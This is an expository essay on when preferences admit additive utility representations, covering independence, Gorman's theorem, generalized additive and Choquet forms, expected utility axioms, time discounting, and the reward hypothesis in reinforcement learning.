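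To reverse this comparison without violating independence, one must also reverse the three comparisons that result from adding b, e or both to each side. The bundles in those comparisons have totals of 33 and 36, 39 and 42, and 55 and 58. No other bundle has a total between those of the two bundles in any of the four pairs, so swapping the bundles within each pair changes no other comparison. The result is a complete, transitive and independent ranking of all 32 bundles that no assignment of values to the items can represent.

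Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg observed that no such example exists with fewer than five items. Maclagan counted the independent orderings without ties, treating orderings as the same if they differ only in the names of the items. All 14 orderings of bundles of four items are additive. With five items, 516 of 546 are additive; with six, 124,187 of 169,444; and with seven, about 215 million of 560 million, or 38 percent. She asks whether the share falls to zero as the number of items grows. Independence is therefore weaker evidence of additivity when there are more items, though these counts don't measure how often real agents have non-additive preferences.

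Edelman and colleagues report that when a preference order over sets of five items has no exact additive representation, one can still find values that never reverse a strict preference, although they turn some strict preferences into ties. In the example, one such assignment gives a to e the values 3, 6, 4, 7 and 8. With six items, even such values may not exist.

The problem would appear if the agent also ranked bundles with several copies of an item. It would then have to rank b against two a's, and either answer would conflict with independence. Maclagan notes that an ordering is additive if one can extend it to bundles with any number of copies while preserving independence. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) also bases a test on extending the ordering to a larger domain. In the probabilistic version, Ibeling and colleagues replace the infinite list of cancellation conditions with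 independence and a rule that lets one split any event into two equally likely halves.

### Many utilities for one ranking

Fishburn writes that an additive utility on a finite set is "not generally unique in any simple sense". Suppose an agent ranks three items in the order a, b, c, from worst to best, and considers c worse than the bundle ab. If its utility is additive, it must rank all eight bundles in the order empty bundle, a, b, c, ab, ac, bc, abc, from worst to best.

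The values 4, 5 and 8 fit this ranking, and so do 4, 7 and 8. The step from b to c is three times as large as the step from a to b in the first set, but a third as large in the second. Both sets imply the same preferences in all 28 comparisons between bundles, so these comparisons cannot be used to choose between the two sets.

The solutions form a cone: adding two solutions, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another solution. If one scales the values so that they sum to 1, the solutions for a, b and c fill the inside of a triangle with corners at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), (0, ½, ½) and (¼, ¼, ½). So c is worth between a third and a half of the total, and a is worth anything from almost nothing to almost a third. Chevyrev and colleagues describe the general case, in which the solutions fill the interior of a polytope, a higher-dimensional version of such a triangle. (Cones of utilities can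 also represent preferences that leave some options unranked.)

Ties narrow the cone. If the agent were indifferent between a and b, and between c and ab, the values would be in the proportion 1 : 1 : 2, making the utility unique up to scale. In general, making the utility for n items unique up to scale takes n − 1 ties, none of which follows from the others. Strict preferences alone never suffice when there are two or more items, because any solution still satisfies them after a small enough change in its values.

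Solvability guarantees the necessary ties on rich sets, but on a finite set they must come from some other assumption. *A finitistic axiomatization of subjective probability and utility*, for example, assumes that the outcomes are equally spaced in utility, which fixes the ratios of all differences in utility between them.

### What the full test takes

A computer can check all the cancellation conditions at once by linear programming, which maximizes a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Ibeling and colleagues describe a way to handle strict inequalities. Applied to bundles, their method finds item values that sum to 1 and maximize the smallest margin in any strict preference. An additive utility exists exactly when this maximum is positive. For the five-item ranking it is 0, because the margins of the four conflicting preferences add up to 0 under any values.

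For the three-item ranking, the program returns values in the proportion 2 : 3 : 4, with a margin of one ninth. The values 4, 5 and 8 fit the agent's preferences just as well, and the program returns 2, 3 and 4 only because it maximizes the margin. Utilities that researchers fit to the choices of language models can depend on the fitting method in the same way.

Linear programs can be solved in time polynomial in their size, but here the size grows exponentially with the number of items. Five items make 32 bundles and 496 pairs, ten make 1,024 bundles and 523,776 pairs, and twenty make over a million bundles and about 550 billion pairs. An experimenter who relies on transitivity can sort the bundles without asking about every pair, although any method of sorting 32 bundles needs at least 118 questions in the worst case. If she also relies on independence, she can skip pairs of bundles that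 share an item, which leaves 121 pairs for five items and 29,524 for ten, but she would then be assuming part of what she wanted to test.

An experimenter who already knows that the utility is additive needs far fewer answers to determine the ranking. The important comparisons are the "flippable" ones, which can be reversed, as in the five-item example, by swapping only neighbouring bundles. Chevyrev and colleagues report that an additive ordering of five items without ties has between five and eight flippable comparisons, and that all its other comparisons follow from them. However, the experimenter doesn't know in advance which comparisons are flippable, and the answers to them can't establish additivity. Maclagan gives a six-item ranking that is not additive, even though the values 6, 14, 15, 18, 28 and 38 agree with all five of its flippable comparisons.

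Checking only short lists of comparisons isn't enough either. If a ranking of n items has no ties and satisfies independence but isn't additive, it has a contradiction involving at most n + 1 different comparisons, though some may have to be repeated. But Peter Fishburn showed in 1997 that for every n ≥ 6, there is some such ranking in which every contradiction involves at least n − 1 different comparisons. Ibeling and colleagues use his result to prove that no finite list of axioms suffices for every number of items without a further rule, such as the splitting of events.

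An experimenter with only some of the answers can still run the linear program on them. If it has no solution and the recorded answers are correct, no additive utility fits the agent's preferences. If it has a solution, the answers to the remaining questions could still rule out an additive utility. In the five-item example, an additive utility fits any three of the four conflicting preferences, so the experimenter would have to ask about all four pairs to discover the conflict.

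## When attributes interact

The additive theorems require independence for every group of attributes, but many agents satisfy it only for some groups. In *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, Bergstrom gives the example of a commuter who prefers a car and 10 gallons of gasoline to a bicycle and 10 gallons of gasoline. Without gasoline, she would prefer the bicycle, since the car won't move. Her ranking of the two vehicles depends on the amount of gasoline, even though it is the same in both options, so no additive utility function can represent her preferences.

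### Separable groups

A group of attributes is separable if the levels of the other attributes don't affect the ranking of options that differ only within the group. The commuter's vehicles are not a separable group, but someone's clothes are if her taste in clothes doesn't depend on what she eats or where she lives.

If a group of attributes is separable, one can write the utility as F(f(x), y), where x is the attributes in the group, y is all the others, and F increases with f(x). The function f is the group's sub-utility. To construct it, Bergstrom fixes the other attributes at some level y₀ and lets f(x) be the utility of (x, y₀). Two bundles with the same f are equally good at y₀, so by separability they are equally good at every other y. The group therefore affects utility only through f(x). If clothes are separable, for example, a shopper can find the clothes that maximize f for any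 clothes budget without thinking about food or rent, and then decide how large the budget should be.

With several disjoint separable groups, the utility takes the form F(f₁, …, fₘ), with one sub-utility per group, but F need not be a sum. Blackorby, Primont and Russell (1975), in *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation*, report that with more than two groups, an additive form exists exactly when every union of groups is also separable. With only two groups, there are no further unions to check, so an additive form requires an extra condition such as Thomsen's.

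Suppose two workers share a machine and the agent cares only about how much they produce. They work x₁ and x₂ hours, the machine makes x₃ pieces per hour, and the utility is (x₁ + x₂)x₃, with all three amounts positive. More of any attribute is always better, and the workers' hours form a separable group with sub-utility x₁ + x₂. But the second worker's hours and the machine's speed are not a separable group. The agent might have to choose between one hour from the second worker at 3 pieces per hour and three hours at 2 pieces per hour. If the first worker works one hour, the totals are 6 and 8, so the agent prefers the second option. If the first worker works five hours, the totals are 18 and 16, so the agent prefers the first.

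The sub-utilities in a nested form show only how options rank. For example, one can replace f by its cube if F first takes the cube root. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, call this lack of uniqueness a major drawback because it can cause problems for an analyst trying to construct the functions from a person's answers.

### Gorman's theorem

Gorman's 1968 theorem concerns separable groups that overlap, meaning that they share at least one attribute and neither contains the other. If A and B are two such groups, the following are separable as well:

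- their union
- their intersection
- the two differences, which are A without B and B without A
- the symmetric difference, which contains everything in A or B except what they share

Keeney (1976) states the theorem in this form in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*. Together, these groups are all the possible unions of three pieces: A without B, the part they share, and B without A. So the utility is additive over these three pieces within the union of A and B.

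Consider a flat with three attributes: its size (1), the money the tenant saves each month (2) and its garden (3). Suppose that {1, 2} and {2, 3} are separable. Then the number of dollars that makes up for losing a room doesn't depend on the garden, and the number that makes up for losing the garden doesn't depend on the size. We haven't assumed anything about whether rooms and gardens affect each other's value.

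Now suppose that when the tenant saves nothing, an extra room is worth as much to her as raising her savings to $100, and so is a garden. Once she saves $100, an extra room is worth a rise to $250. A flat with the extra room and the garden but no savings then ties with one that has the room, no garden and savings of $100, which in turn ties with one that has neither and savings of $250. The first flat also ties with one that has the garden, no extra room and savings of $100. This last flat must therefore tie with the one that has neither and savings of $250, so a garden is also worth a rise from $100 to $250.

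So rooms and gardens mark off the same standard sequence on the savings scale: $0, $100, $250 and so on. She is also indifferent between the room without the garden and the garden without the room, whether she saves nothing or $100, as the separability of the symmetric difference {1, 3} requires. Smaller steps in size and garden give the points in between.

Denti and Pomatto (2024), in *On the events satisfying the sure-thing principle*, use the functional equation behind the general result. Each separable group gives a nested form, and both forms must represent the same preferences:

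F(G(x₁, x₂), x₃) = H(x₁, K(x₂, x₃))

This generalizes the associative law of addition, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). Maksa proved in 2005 that if the attributes vary over intervals and the four functions are continuous and strictly increasing in each argument, then some increasing transformation turns both sides into a sum φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + φ₃(x₃).

Gorman's theorem assumes a complete and continuous ordering, attributes that vary without breaks, and, as Mongin and Pivato note, a set of options that includes every combination of levels. The pieces must also matter. For example, if the agent with the mixing bonus, whose utility was x + y + min(x, y), doesn't care about a third attribute z, then {x, z} and {z, y} are overlapping separable groups. The utility still isn't additive, because an attribute without value can't serve as a common measure for the other two. *Closure Properties of Independence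 Concepts for Continuous Utilities*, which generalizes the theorem and supplements Gorman's proof, shows that the result for differences requires pieces that matter at every level of the other attributes. The result for unions doesn't need so strong a condition.

Separability must also be strict, meaning that a change outside the group can neither reverse a preference within it nor turn that preference into a tie. Suppose the agent that cares only about complete pairs of shoes also needs a set of laces for each pair. Changing one attribute never reverses the agent's preferences over combinations of the other two, but with no laces, all combinations of shoes tie. Every group is separable in the weaker sense that allows such ties, but no additive utility exists. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) constructs examples in which the weaker sense isn't enough for Gorman's theorem itself.

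### Hierarchies and overlapping modules

Suppose an agent consists of modules, each of which evaluates a separable group of attributes. In a strict hierarchy, any two groups are either disjoint or nested. The workers example is a strict hierarchy, with the hours as one module inside the whole, but it has no additive utility. So evidence that an agent is modular isn't evidence that its utility is additive.

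If two separable groups of attributes overlap and Gorman's other conditions hold, the utility must be additive over the overlap and the remainder of each group. The terms are then unique up to scale and origin, whereas the sub-utilities in a hierarchy may only be rankings. Each term can still depend on several attributes. For example, separable groups {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} give a utility of the form f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₃) + h(x₄, x₅), in which attributes 1 and 2 can interact in any way. A sixth attribute outside both groups may also interact with the total.

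Keeney extends the theorem to chains of groups, in which each group after the first overlaps at least one earlier group. For ten attributes, the nine neighbouring pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3}, …, {9, 10} form such a chain. If all nine are separable, the utility is additive over all ten attributes, and one needn't check the rest of the 1,022 groups that contain some but not all of the attributes. (Keeney proves the same closure properties for preferences over lotteries, where the pieces may combine as a product instead of a sum.)

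Separable groups can also overlap in a table. Keeney imagines one with columns for time periods and rows for features such as cost and pollution. Each row shares exactly one cell with each column, so if all the rows and columns are separable, every row group overlaps every column group. This is why Mongin and Pivato arrived at a sum over cells. They didn't need every combination of cell values to be possible, which matters when, for instance, using a durable good now leaves less of it for later.

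### Sums with overlapping terms

Suppose a person plans her dinners for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Pasta is worth 3 and rice 2, but having the same dish on two consecutive evenings lowers the total by 2. If she will eat pasta on Wednesday, she prefers pasta then rice on the first two evenings (a total of 8) to rice then pasta (6). If she will eat rice on Wednesday, she prefers rice then pasta (7 against 5).

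Monday and Tuesday are therefore not a separable group, and the utility isn't additive over the three evenings. It is still a sum of the form f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂, x₃). A sum like this, whose terms depend on possibly overlapping groups of attributes, is called a generalized additive utility. The groups here are again {1, 2} and {2, 3}, but Gorman's theorem doesn't apply, because Tuesday's dinner affects both terms and neither group is separable.

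The form restricts preferences only if the groups are small, since a single term that depends on every attribute can represent any utility function. Small groups can also greatly reduce the number of values to specify. For ten attributes with five levels each, an unrestricted utility function has 9,765,625 values, while a sum over the nine neighbouring pairs has 225.

The terms of such a sum are not unique, even up to scale and origin. The value of Tuesday's dinner can go into f, into g or partly into each. More generally, adding any function of x₂ to f and subtracting it from g leaves every total unchanged. So it makes no sense to ask how much of the plan's value comes from the first term.

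Qin and Rommeswinkel (2017), in *Conditionally additive utility representations*, deal with this by giving the shared attribute its own term. They write the utility as f(x, z) + g(y, z) + h(z), where z is the shared attribute, and set f and g to zero at chosen reference levels of x and y. With rice as the reference dish, the first term is the value of replacing Monday's rice with pasta, which is 3 if Tuesday's dinner is rice and −1 if it is pasta. When the attributes vary continuously, these normalized terms are unique up to scale and origin.

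Qin and Rommeswinkel call this form conditionally additive because it is additive in x and y once z is fixed. It requires conditional independence, meaning that for a fixed z, the ranking of levels of x doesn't depend on y, and the ranking of levels of y doesn't depend on x. Conditional independence isn't enough, because the scales at different levels of z might not match. Suppose the utility is x + y at one level of z and (x + y)² at another. At each level the agent ranks pairs by x + y, so conditional independence holds. The pair (2, 2) at the first level ties with (1, 1) at the second, since both have utility 4. Raising x from 2 to 7 at the first level and from 1 to 2 at the second gives another tie, at 9, and so do the same changes in y. If the utility were conditionally additive, making both changes at each level would also produce a tie. But (7, 7) at the first level has utility 14,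 and (2, 2) at the second has utility 16. Qin and Rommeswinkel's generalized Reidemeister condition, a relative of the Thomsen condition, rules out such mismatches.

With more attributes, there are several ways to arrange the overlaps. In one, each term depends on an attribute and its predecessor:

f₂(x₂, x₁) + f₃(x₃, x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ, xₙ₋₁)

This form suits consumption over time when people form habits, become addicted or have had enough of something. Qin and Rommeswinkel show that a continuous ordering has this form exactly when, for each period other than the first and last, the periods before and after it satisfy their conditions with that period held fixed. In another form, every term shares the same attribute, which acts as a reference point. For instance, the value a household puts on each good may depend on what the neighbours have.

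### Complements and substitutes

When there are only two attributes and they interact, a term that covers both doesn't restrict the utility at all. The Choquet integral is a more specific alternative. It needs a value function for each attribute, f₁ and f₂, and a weight between 0 and 1 for each attribute. The weights don't have to add up to 1. The utility is

min(f₁, f₂) + w × |f₁ − f₂|

where w is the weight of whichever attribute has the higher value. Timonin (2015), in *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets*, lists the special cases. If both weights are 0, the utility is the lower of the two values, as with left and right shoes. If both are 1, it is the higher value, and the attributes are perfect substitutes. If the weights add up to 1, the utility is an ordinary weighted sum. Weights that add up to less than 1 describe attributes that complement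 each other, and weights that add up to more than 1 describe attributes that can partly replace each other.

The agent with the mixing bonus fits this form. When x is larger than y, its utility x + y + min(x, y) equals x + 2y, which is three times y + ⅓(x − y). By symmetry, the same holds with x and y exchanged. So its preferences have a Choquet representation with both weights equal to ⅓, but no additive one. The utility is a weighted sum on each side of the line x = y, and the hexagon around (1, 3) that failed to close has corners on both sides.

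The Choquet integral requires the levels of the agent's two values to be comparable, because the formula depends on which value is higher. An additive utility requires only that differences in value be comparable. Comparing levels may seem natural for the two ingredients, since both come in litres, but Timonin points out that a car buyer would have to compare a colour with a level of fuel consumption. Earlier axioms for the Choquet integral avoided this problem because they applied only when all attributes take values from the same set.

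Timonin instead derives the comparison from the preferences themselves. Each option defines one region of options with at least as much of the first attribute and at most as much of the second, and another region of options with at most as much of the first and at least as much of the second. One of his axioms requires triple cancellation, the condition that makes a sum possible with two attributes, to hold in at least one of these regions. In the mixing example, a litre of the second ingredient is worth two litres of the first when x is larger than y, but only half a litre when x is smaller. An observer who knew nothing about litres could find where this rate changes and conclude that the two values are equal there. If the weights add to 1, the rate is the same everywhere, and the agent's preferences don't determine which levels of the two attributes are equally good.

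## Adding over chance and over time

So far the agent has known what each option would give it. When chance decides the outcome, the usual sum runs over what might happen. A lottery that gives the outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ has the expected utility

p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Expected utility is an additive representation with one term per outcome, where each term must be proportional to the outcome's probability. The theorems about attributes don't directly yield this representation, because they require every combination of entries to be possible. When the entries are probabilities, some combinations are impossible because the entries must add up to 1.

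### Measuring outcomes with lotteries

Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people judge risky ventures by their expected utility. He was trying to explain how people value a game that his cousin Nicholas had invented. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player receives 2ⁿ dollars if the first heads comes on the nth toss. Each possible n adds one dollar to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite. But Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, estimates that anyone but the very rich would gladly sell the right to play for $25 or $30. Bernoulli's explanation was that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has more.

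Bernoulli took the utilities and the rule of averaging them for granted. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived both from preferences over lotteries. Their axioms, in the version that Fishburn uses, are that the ordering of lotteries is complete and transitive, and that for any lotteries p, q and r:

- Independence: if the agent prefers p to q, it also prefers a mixture of p and r to the same mixture of q and r.
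- Continuity: if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture of them is worse than q.

An agent satisfies these axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by expected utility for some function u, which is unique up to scale and origin. (Without completeness, a set of functions can take the place of u.) Defenders of independence usually imagine that a coin toss determines whether the agent gets r or its choice of p or q. The choice makes no difference if the toss gives r, and otherwise the agent gets the lottery it chose.

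The proof measures each outcome against the best and the worst one. Suppose the best outcome is a flat in the centre, the worst is a friend's sofa, and a flat in the suburbs is somewhere in between. A larger chance of the central flat, with the sofa otherwise, is always better. For instance, an 80 percent chance and a 60 percent chance of the central flat both include a 60 percent chance of the flat and a 20 percent chance of the sofa. They differ only in the remaining 20 percent, where the first gives the central flat and the second gives the sofa, so by independence the first is better.

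As the chance of the central flat rises from 0 to 1, the lottery goes from being worse than the suburban flat to being better at some probability λ. At λ itself the two must tie. If the lottery were better there, then by continuity it would still be better with a slightly lower chance of the central flat and a slightly higher chance of the sofa. But the lottery is worse than the suburban flat whenever the chance of the central flat is below λ. The same argument in the other direction shows that the lottery can't be worse at λ. The utility of the suburban flat is λ, say 0.7.

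The last step is substitution. Fishburn proves from the axioms that if part of a lottery is replaced with something equally good, the agent is indifferent between the old lottery and the new one. For example, a lottery might give the central flat with probability ¼, the suburban flat with probability ½ and the sofa with probability ¼. The suburban flat is as good as a 0.7 chance of the central flat and a 0.3 chance of the sofa. Substituting that gamble makes the total chance of the central flat ¼ + ½ × 0.7 = 0.6, which is the original lottery's expected utility if the central flat has utility 1 and the sofa 0. Every lottery reduces to some chance of the central flat in this way, and the agent prefers the larger chance. The only arbitrary choices were the numbers 1 and 0. If there is no best or worst outcome, Fishburn carries out the same construction between pairs of lotteries and matches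 the scales where the intervals overlap.

These utilities need not match strength of preference. If someone feels that going from $0 to $40 is as big an improvement as going from $40 to $100, then $40 is midway between $0 and $100 on Bernoulli's scale. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, the midpoint is the sum she finds exactly as good as an even chance of $0 or $100, which might be $30. Fishburn says economists took about a decade to clear up this confusion, partly because they had long used "utility" to mean a quantity of satisfaction.

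### When nobody supplies the probabilities

In most decisions, nobody states the odds. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage therefore replaces lotteries with acts. An act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, such as $50 if it rains, $20 if it snows and nothing if it stays dry. His sure-thing principle applies independence to states instead of attributes, so an outcome that two acts share in some state doesn't affect their ranking.

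If at least three states matter and outcomes vary continuously, Debreu's theorem therefore already gives a sum of state-specific terms:

V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ)

For a sum over states to be an expected utility, each term must be a probability times a utility function that is the same in every state. The sure-thing principle doesn't guarantee this. Suppose x dollars are worth x in the rain and x³ in dry weather. More money is better in both states, but the second dollar adds as much as the first in the rain and seven times as much in dry weather. No choice of probabilities can make both terms multiples of the same function.

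Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann closed this gap in 1963 by letting an act give a lottery with known chances in each state. The von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms then imply that the agent ranks acts by a sum over states, where each term is the expected utility of that state's lottery and the utility function may differ between states. Anscombe and Aumann also assume state-independence, which requires the agent to rank lotteries the same way in every state that matters. Since a ranking of lotteries fixes the utility function up to scale and origin, the functions for these states must all be rescaled and shifted copies of a single u. The scale factors, divided by their sum, are the agent's probabilities.

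Savage did not assume known chances. If an agent would rather win a prize in the event of A than the same prize in the event of B, Savage takes the agent to regard A as more likely. The five-item counterexample shows that independence alone doesn't guarantee that numerical probabilities fit such a ranking. Savage therefore assumed that one can divide the states into arbitrarily unlikely events, which requires infinitely many states. He also required that the ranking of outcomes be the same in every event that matters, and that the prize not affect which event the agent chooses to bet on. The resulting probabilities are unique, and acts can then replace lotteries in the calibration proof.

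How much these probabilities say about beliefs is another matter. Suppose an agent ranks acts by ½u(x) + ½u(y), where x is the outcome if it rains and y the outcome if it doesn't. One can write the same sum as

¼ × 2u(x) + ¾ × ⅔u(y)

An observer can't tell from the agent's choices whether it thinks rain has a probability of ½, or thinks the probability is ¼ and cares three times as much about what it gets when it rains. Any other pair of positive probabilities would also fit the choices, if the utilities in each state were rescaled to match. Nothing favours one of these splits over the rest unless the agent's preferences satisfy state-independence. In that case exactly one split uses the same utility function in both states, and the probabilities in the theorems come from that split. But the axiom restricts only preferences, so the agent that cares more about what it gets when it rains satisfies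 it too. Reading the probabilities as beliefs therefore requires the extra assumption that outcomes are worth the same to the agent in every state.

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the distinction between acts, states and outcomes. His agent ranks propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. If A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities. So probability times desirability is additive over incompatible propositions. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a theorem giving conditions under which a ranking has such a representation.

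Uniqueness is weaker here. If a proposition that is certain to be true has desirability 0, and every desirability D is between −1 and 1, then each probability P can be replaced with P(1 + ½D) and each desirability with D/(1 + ½D). Each product of probability and desirability stays the same, the new probabilities are positive and still add up to 1, and the ranking doesn't change because D/(1 + ½D) rises with D. For example, if A and its negation each had probability ½, with desirabilities 1 and −1, they now have probabilities ¾ and ¼, with desirabilities ⅔ and −2. Both assignments of probabilities and desirabilities fit the agent's preferences equally well. The probabilities are unique only if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit.

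### The same chances, differently combined

An agent that adds over chance needn't add over attributes. The functions x + y + xy and log(1 + x) + log(1 + y) represent the same additive ordering of sure options, but as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities they describe agents with different preferences over gambles. Suppose each agent must choose between an even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0) and an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1). The expected utilities are 1.5 and 1 under the first function, so that agent prefers the gamble that gives both attributes or neither. They are both log 2 under the second function, so that agent is indifferent.

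The two lotteries give the same chances for each attribute taken separately and differ only in which levels occur together. Fishburn proved in 1965 that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is a sum over attributes if and only if the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that differ only in this way. He calls this condition value independence.

With two attributes, even chances are enough. Choose a bad option (x₀, y₀) and give it utility 0. If an even chance of (x, y) or (x₀, y₀) ties with an even chance of (x, y₀) or (x₀, y), then

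u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y)

which is already the sum. For flats, the test is whether someone minds choosing between an even chance of a large central flat or a small remote one, and an even chance of a large remote flat or a small central one. Many people plausibly would mind, since the second lottery guarantees them at least something good.

Utility independence is a weaker condition that such a person may still satisfy. It requires that her ranking of lotteries over one attribute not depend on the level of the other. Write u₁(x) for u(x, y₀) and u₂(y) for u(x₀, y). For any fixed y, the function u(x, y) ranks lotteries over x in the same way as u₁, so it must be a rescaled and shifted copy of u₁. That makes it u₂(y) + b(y)u₁(x) for some factor b(y). By the same argument with the attributes exchanged, it is also u₁(x) + c(x)u₂(y). Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

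(b(y) − 1)/u₂(y) = (c(x) − 1)/u₁(x)

The left side doesn't depend on x and the right side doesn't depend on y, so both are equal to a constant k, and

u = u₁ + u₂ + k u₁u₂

If k is 0, this is a sum. Otherwise, multiplying by k and adding 1 turns it into a product, (1 + ku) = (1 + ku₁)(1 + ku₂). Ralph Keeney derived this multiplicative form in 1968, and it is central to his 1976 book with Howard Raiffa on multiattribute decisions. A positive k, as in x + y + xy, where k is 1, means the agent would rather have good levels together, and a negative k means it would rather hedge.

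Fishburn reports that the product still has a single constant k when there are more attributes, provided that every group of attributes is utility independent of the others. An analyst then needs only one function per attribute and the value of k.

### Consumption over time

The attributes can also be what the agent consumes in each period. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied plans with an infinite future. His central postulate was stationarity, which means that if two plans begin with the same consumption, dropping that first period and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change their ranking. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* gives the example of a planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow and must then also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

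Stationarity alone doesn't produce a sum. The other important axiom is what Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, call initial-tradeoff independence. Under this axiom, consumption from the third period onwards has no effect on how the agent trades off the first period against the second. They prove that these two axioms, along with some technical ones, hold exactly when the agent ranks plans by

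u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …

with a discount factor ρ between 0 and 1. The factor is unique, and u is unique up to scale and origin.

Gorman's theorem explains why the utility is a sum. Stationarity makes the periods from the second onwards a separable group, and initial-tradeoff independence makes the first two periods another. The groups overlap in the second period, so the utility is additive over the first period, the second and all the rest. Applying stationarity again separates the third period, then the fourth, and so on. The agent also ranks plans that start tomorrow the same way as plans that start today. Each period's term is therefore, by the uniqueness of additive utilities, the previous one multiplied by the same factor every time.

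The requirement that ρ be less than 1 comes from the infinite horizon, not from an extra assumption about taste. If ρ were 1 or more, the total for almost any constant plan would be infinite. Bleichrodt and colleagues exclude this with an axiom that, roughly, a sufficiently remote future can't overturn a strict preference. Koopmans had shown that his own postulates imply impatience for broad classes of plans. The HET Website describes the ethical consequences for a planner who cares about all generations. Without discounting, the planner could justify starving the present generation for a tiny gain to each of the infinitely many that follow, but a planner who discounts could justify damage whose victims live far enough in the future.

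Koopmans applied his axioms to every conceivable plan, which forces u to be bounded. If u had no upper limit and ρ were ½, some plan would give utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each period would contribute 2 after discounting, so the total would be infinite. Savage's axioms also force utility to be bounded, because otherwise one could construct an act like Nicholas Bernoulli's game with payoffs in utility. Bleichrodt and colleagues repair this flaw in Koopmans's theorem by ranking only plans that are as good as some constant plan and whose remote future matters little. Both conditions refer only to preferences, so the theorem doesn't presuppose the utilities it is meant to derive.

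Stationarity describes people's actual preferences less accurately than the other axioms here. Someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow may well prefer two apples in a month and a day to one in a month. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that such violations prompted the hyperbolic models, in which discounting is steeper over the near future.

When consumption is uncertain, a weaker set of axioms gives a more general formula. Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, requires that the ranking of lotteries over future consumption not depend on past consumption. With stationarity and continuity, the utility of consuming c now and then following the plan y is

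U(c, y) = v(c) + B(c)U(y)

The factor B(c) is between 0 and 1 but can vary with current consumption. Epstein needs a further axiom to make it constant and so recover the ordinary discounted sum. Under this axiom, the ranking of lotteries over the first two periods must not depend on what comes later.

Fishburn's test distinguishes the two formulas. If the factor B falls as consumption rises, the agent prefers a coin flip between feast-then-famine and famine-then-feast to a coin flip between two feasts and two famines. If B is constant, the agent is indifferent between the two coin flips.

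### When a reward can stand for a goal

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the sum of numerical rewards, one for each step. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that such a sum can express everything we mean by goals and purposes. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) asked which axioms would make it true. Their agent moves between states and has preferences over lotteries of trajectories, which are finite sequences of steps. The theorems for attributes don't apply because many combinations of steps are impossible, since each step must begin in the state where the previous one ended.

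The von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms give every trajectory a utility, but the number for a long trajectory need have nothing to do with the numbers for its parts. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add memorylessness, which means that the past doesn't affect the ranking of possible futures. Putting a step t in front of every future then leaves the ranking of lotteries over futures unchanged. So the utilities with t in front must be a rescaled and shifted copy of the utilities without it:

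u(t, then τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

The shift r(t) is a reward, and m(t) is a positive multiplier on the utility of everything that follows. This is Epstein's formula with steps in place of consumption, except that the multiplier can be larger than 1.

In a plain sum of rewards, a step changes the total by the same amount whatever comes after it. This is no longer true if the step also multiplies the value of the future. For example, a step with a reward of 2 and a multiplier of ½ turns a future worth 2 into one worth 3, but turns a future worth 10 into one worth 7. An agent with these preferences can ignore the past when choosing what to do next, but it doesn't maximize a sum of rewards.

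Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive the plain sum from a stronger axiom, additivity, which allows changes to the opening steps in a single branch of a lottery. It implies that an even-chance lottery between "t, then τ" and nothing is exactly as good as one between t alone and τ alone. Substituting the formula gives m(t)u(τ) = u(τ), so the multiplier must be 1 unless u(τ) = 0. This is the same even-chance test as before, with a step and its future as the two attributes.

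The rewards are unique up to multiplication by a positive constant. Adding a constant to every reward can change the agent's preferences because trajectories differ in length, so adding 1, for example, would favour the longer ones. If the agent cares only about the final state, as in chess but not in figure skating, the utility of a trajectory simplifies further to the value of its final state minus the value of its initial state.

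*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) covers discounted, average and undiscounted rewards with a single axiom. It starts from preferences over histories of observations and actions, without reference to any particular environment. Under the axiom, temporal γ-indifference, putting a step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Stating this doesn't require utilities, because the even-chance comparisons used above, with their odds adjusted, express ratios of utility differences. This axiom and the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms all hold exactly when the agent maximizes expected total reward with the discount γ(t).

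The discount is therefore part of the agent's preferences, and a designer can't choose it for convenience. The axiom is equivalent to additivity if γ(t) is always 1, and to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any non-negative number. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to the common case of one fixed discount for all steps.

Bowling and colleagues point out that without such an axiom the reward hypothesis would be trivially true. One could define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings about, and the rewards would add up to the utility of the whole history. But computing each reward might require remembering everything that had happened so far.

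Some ordinary goals violate the axioms. Someone who dislikes having the same dinner twice in a row prefers rice tonight if she had pasta yesterday, and pasta if she had rice, so her ranking of futures depends on the past. Counting yesterday's dinner as part of the current state solves this, because the reward for each evening can then include the penalty for repetition.

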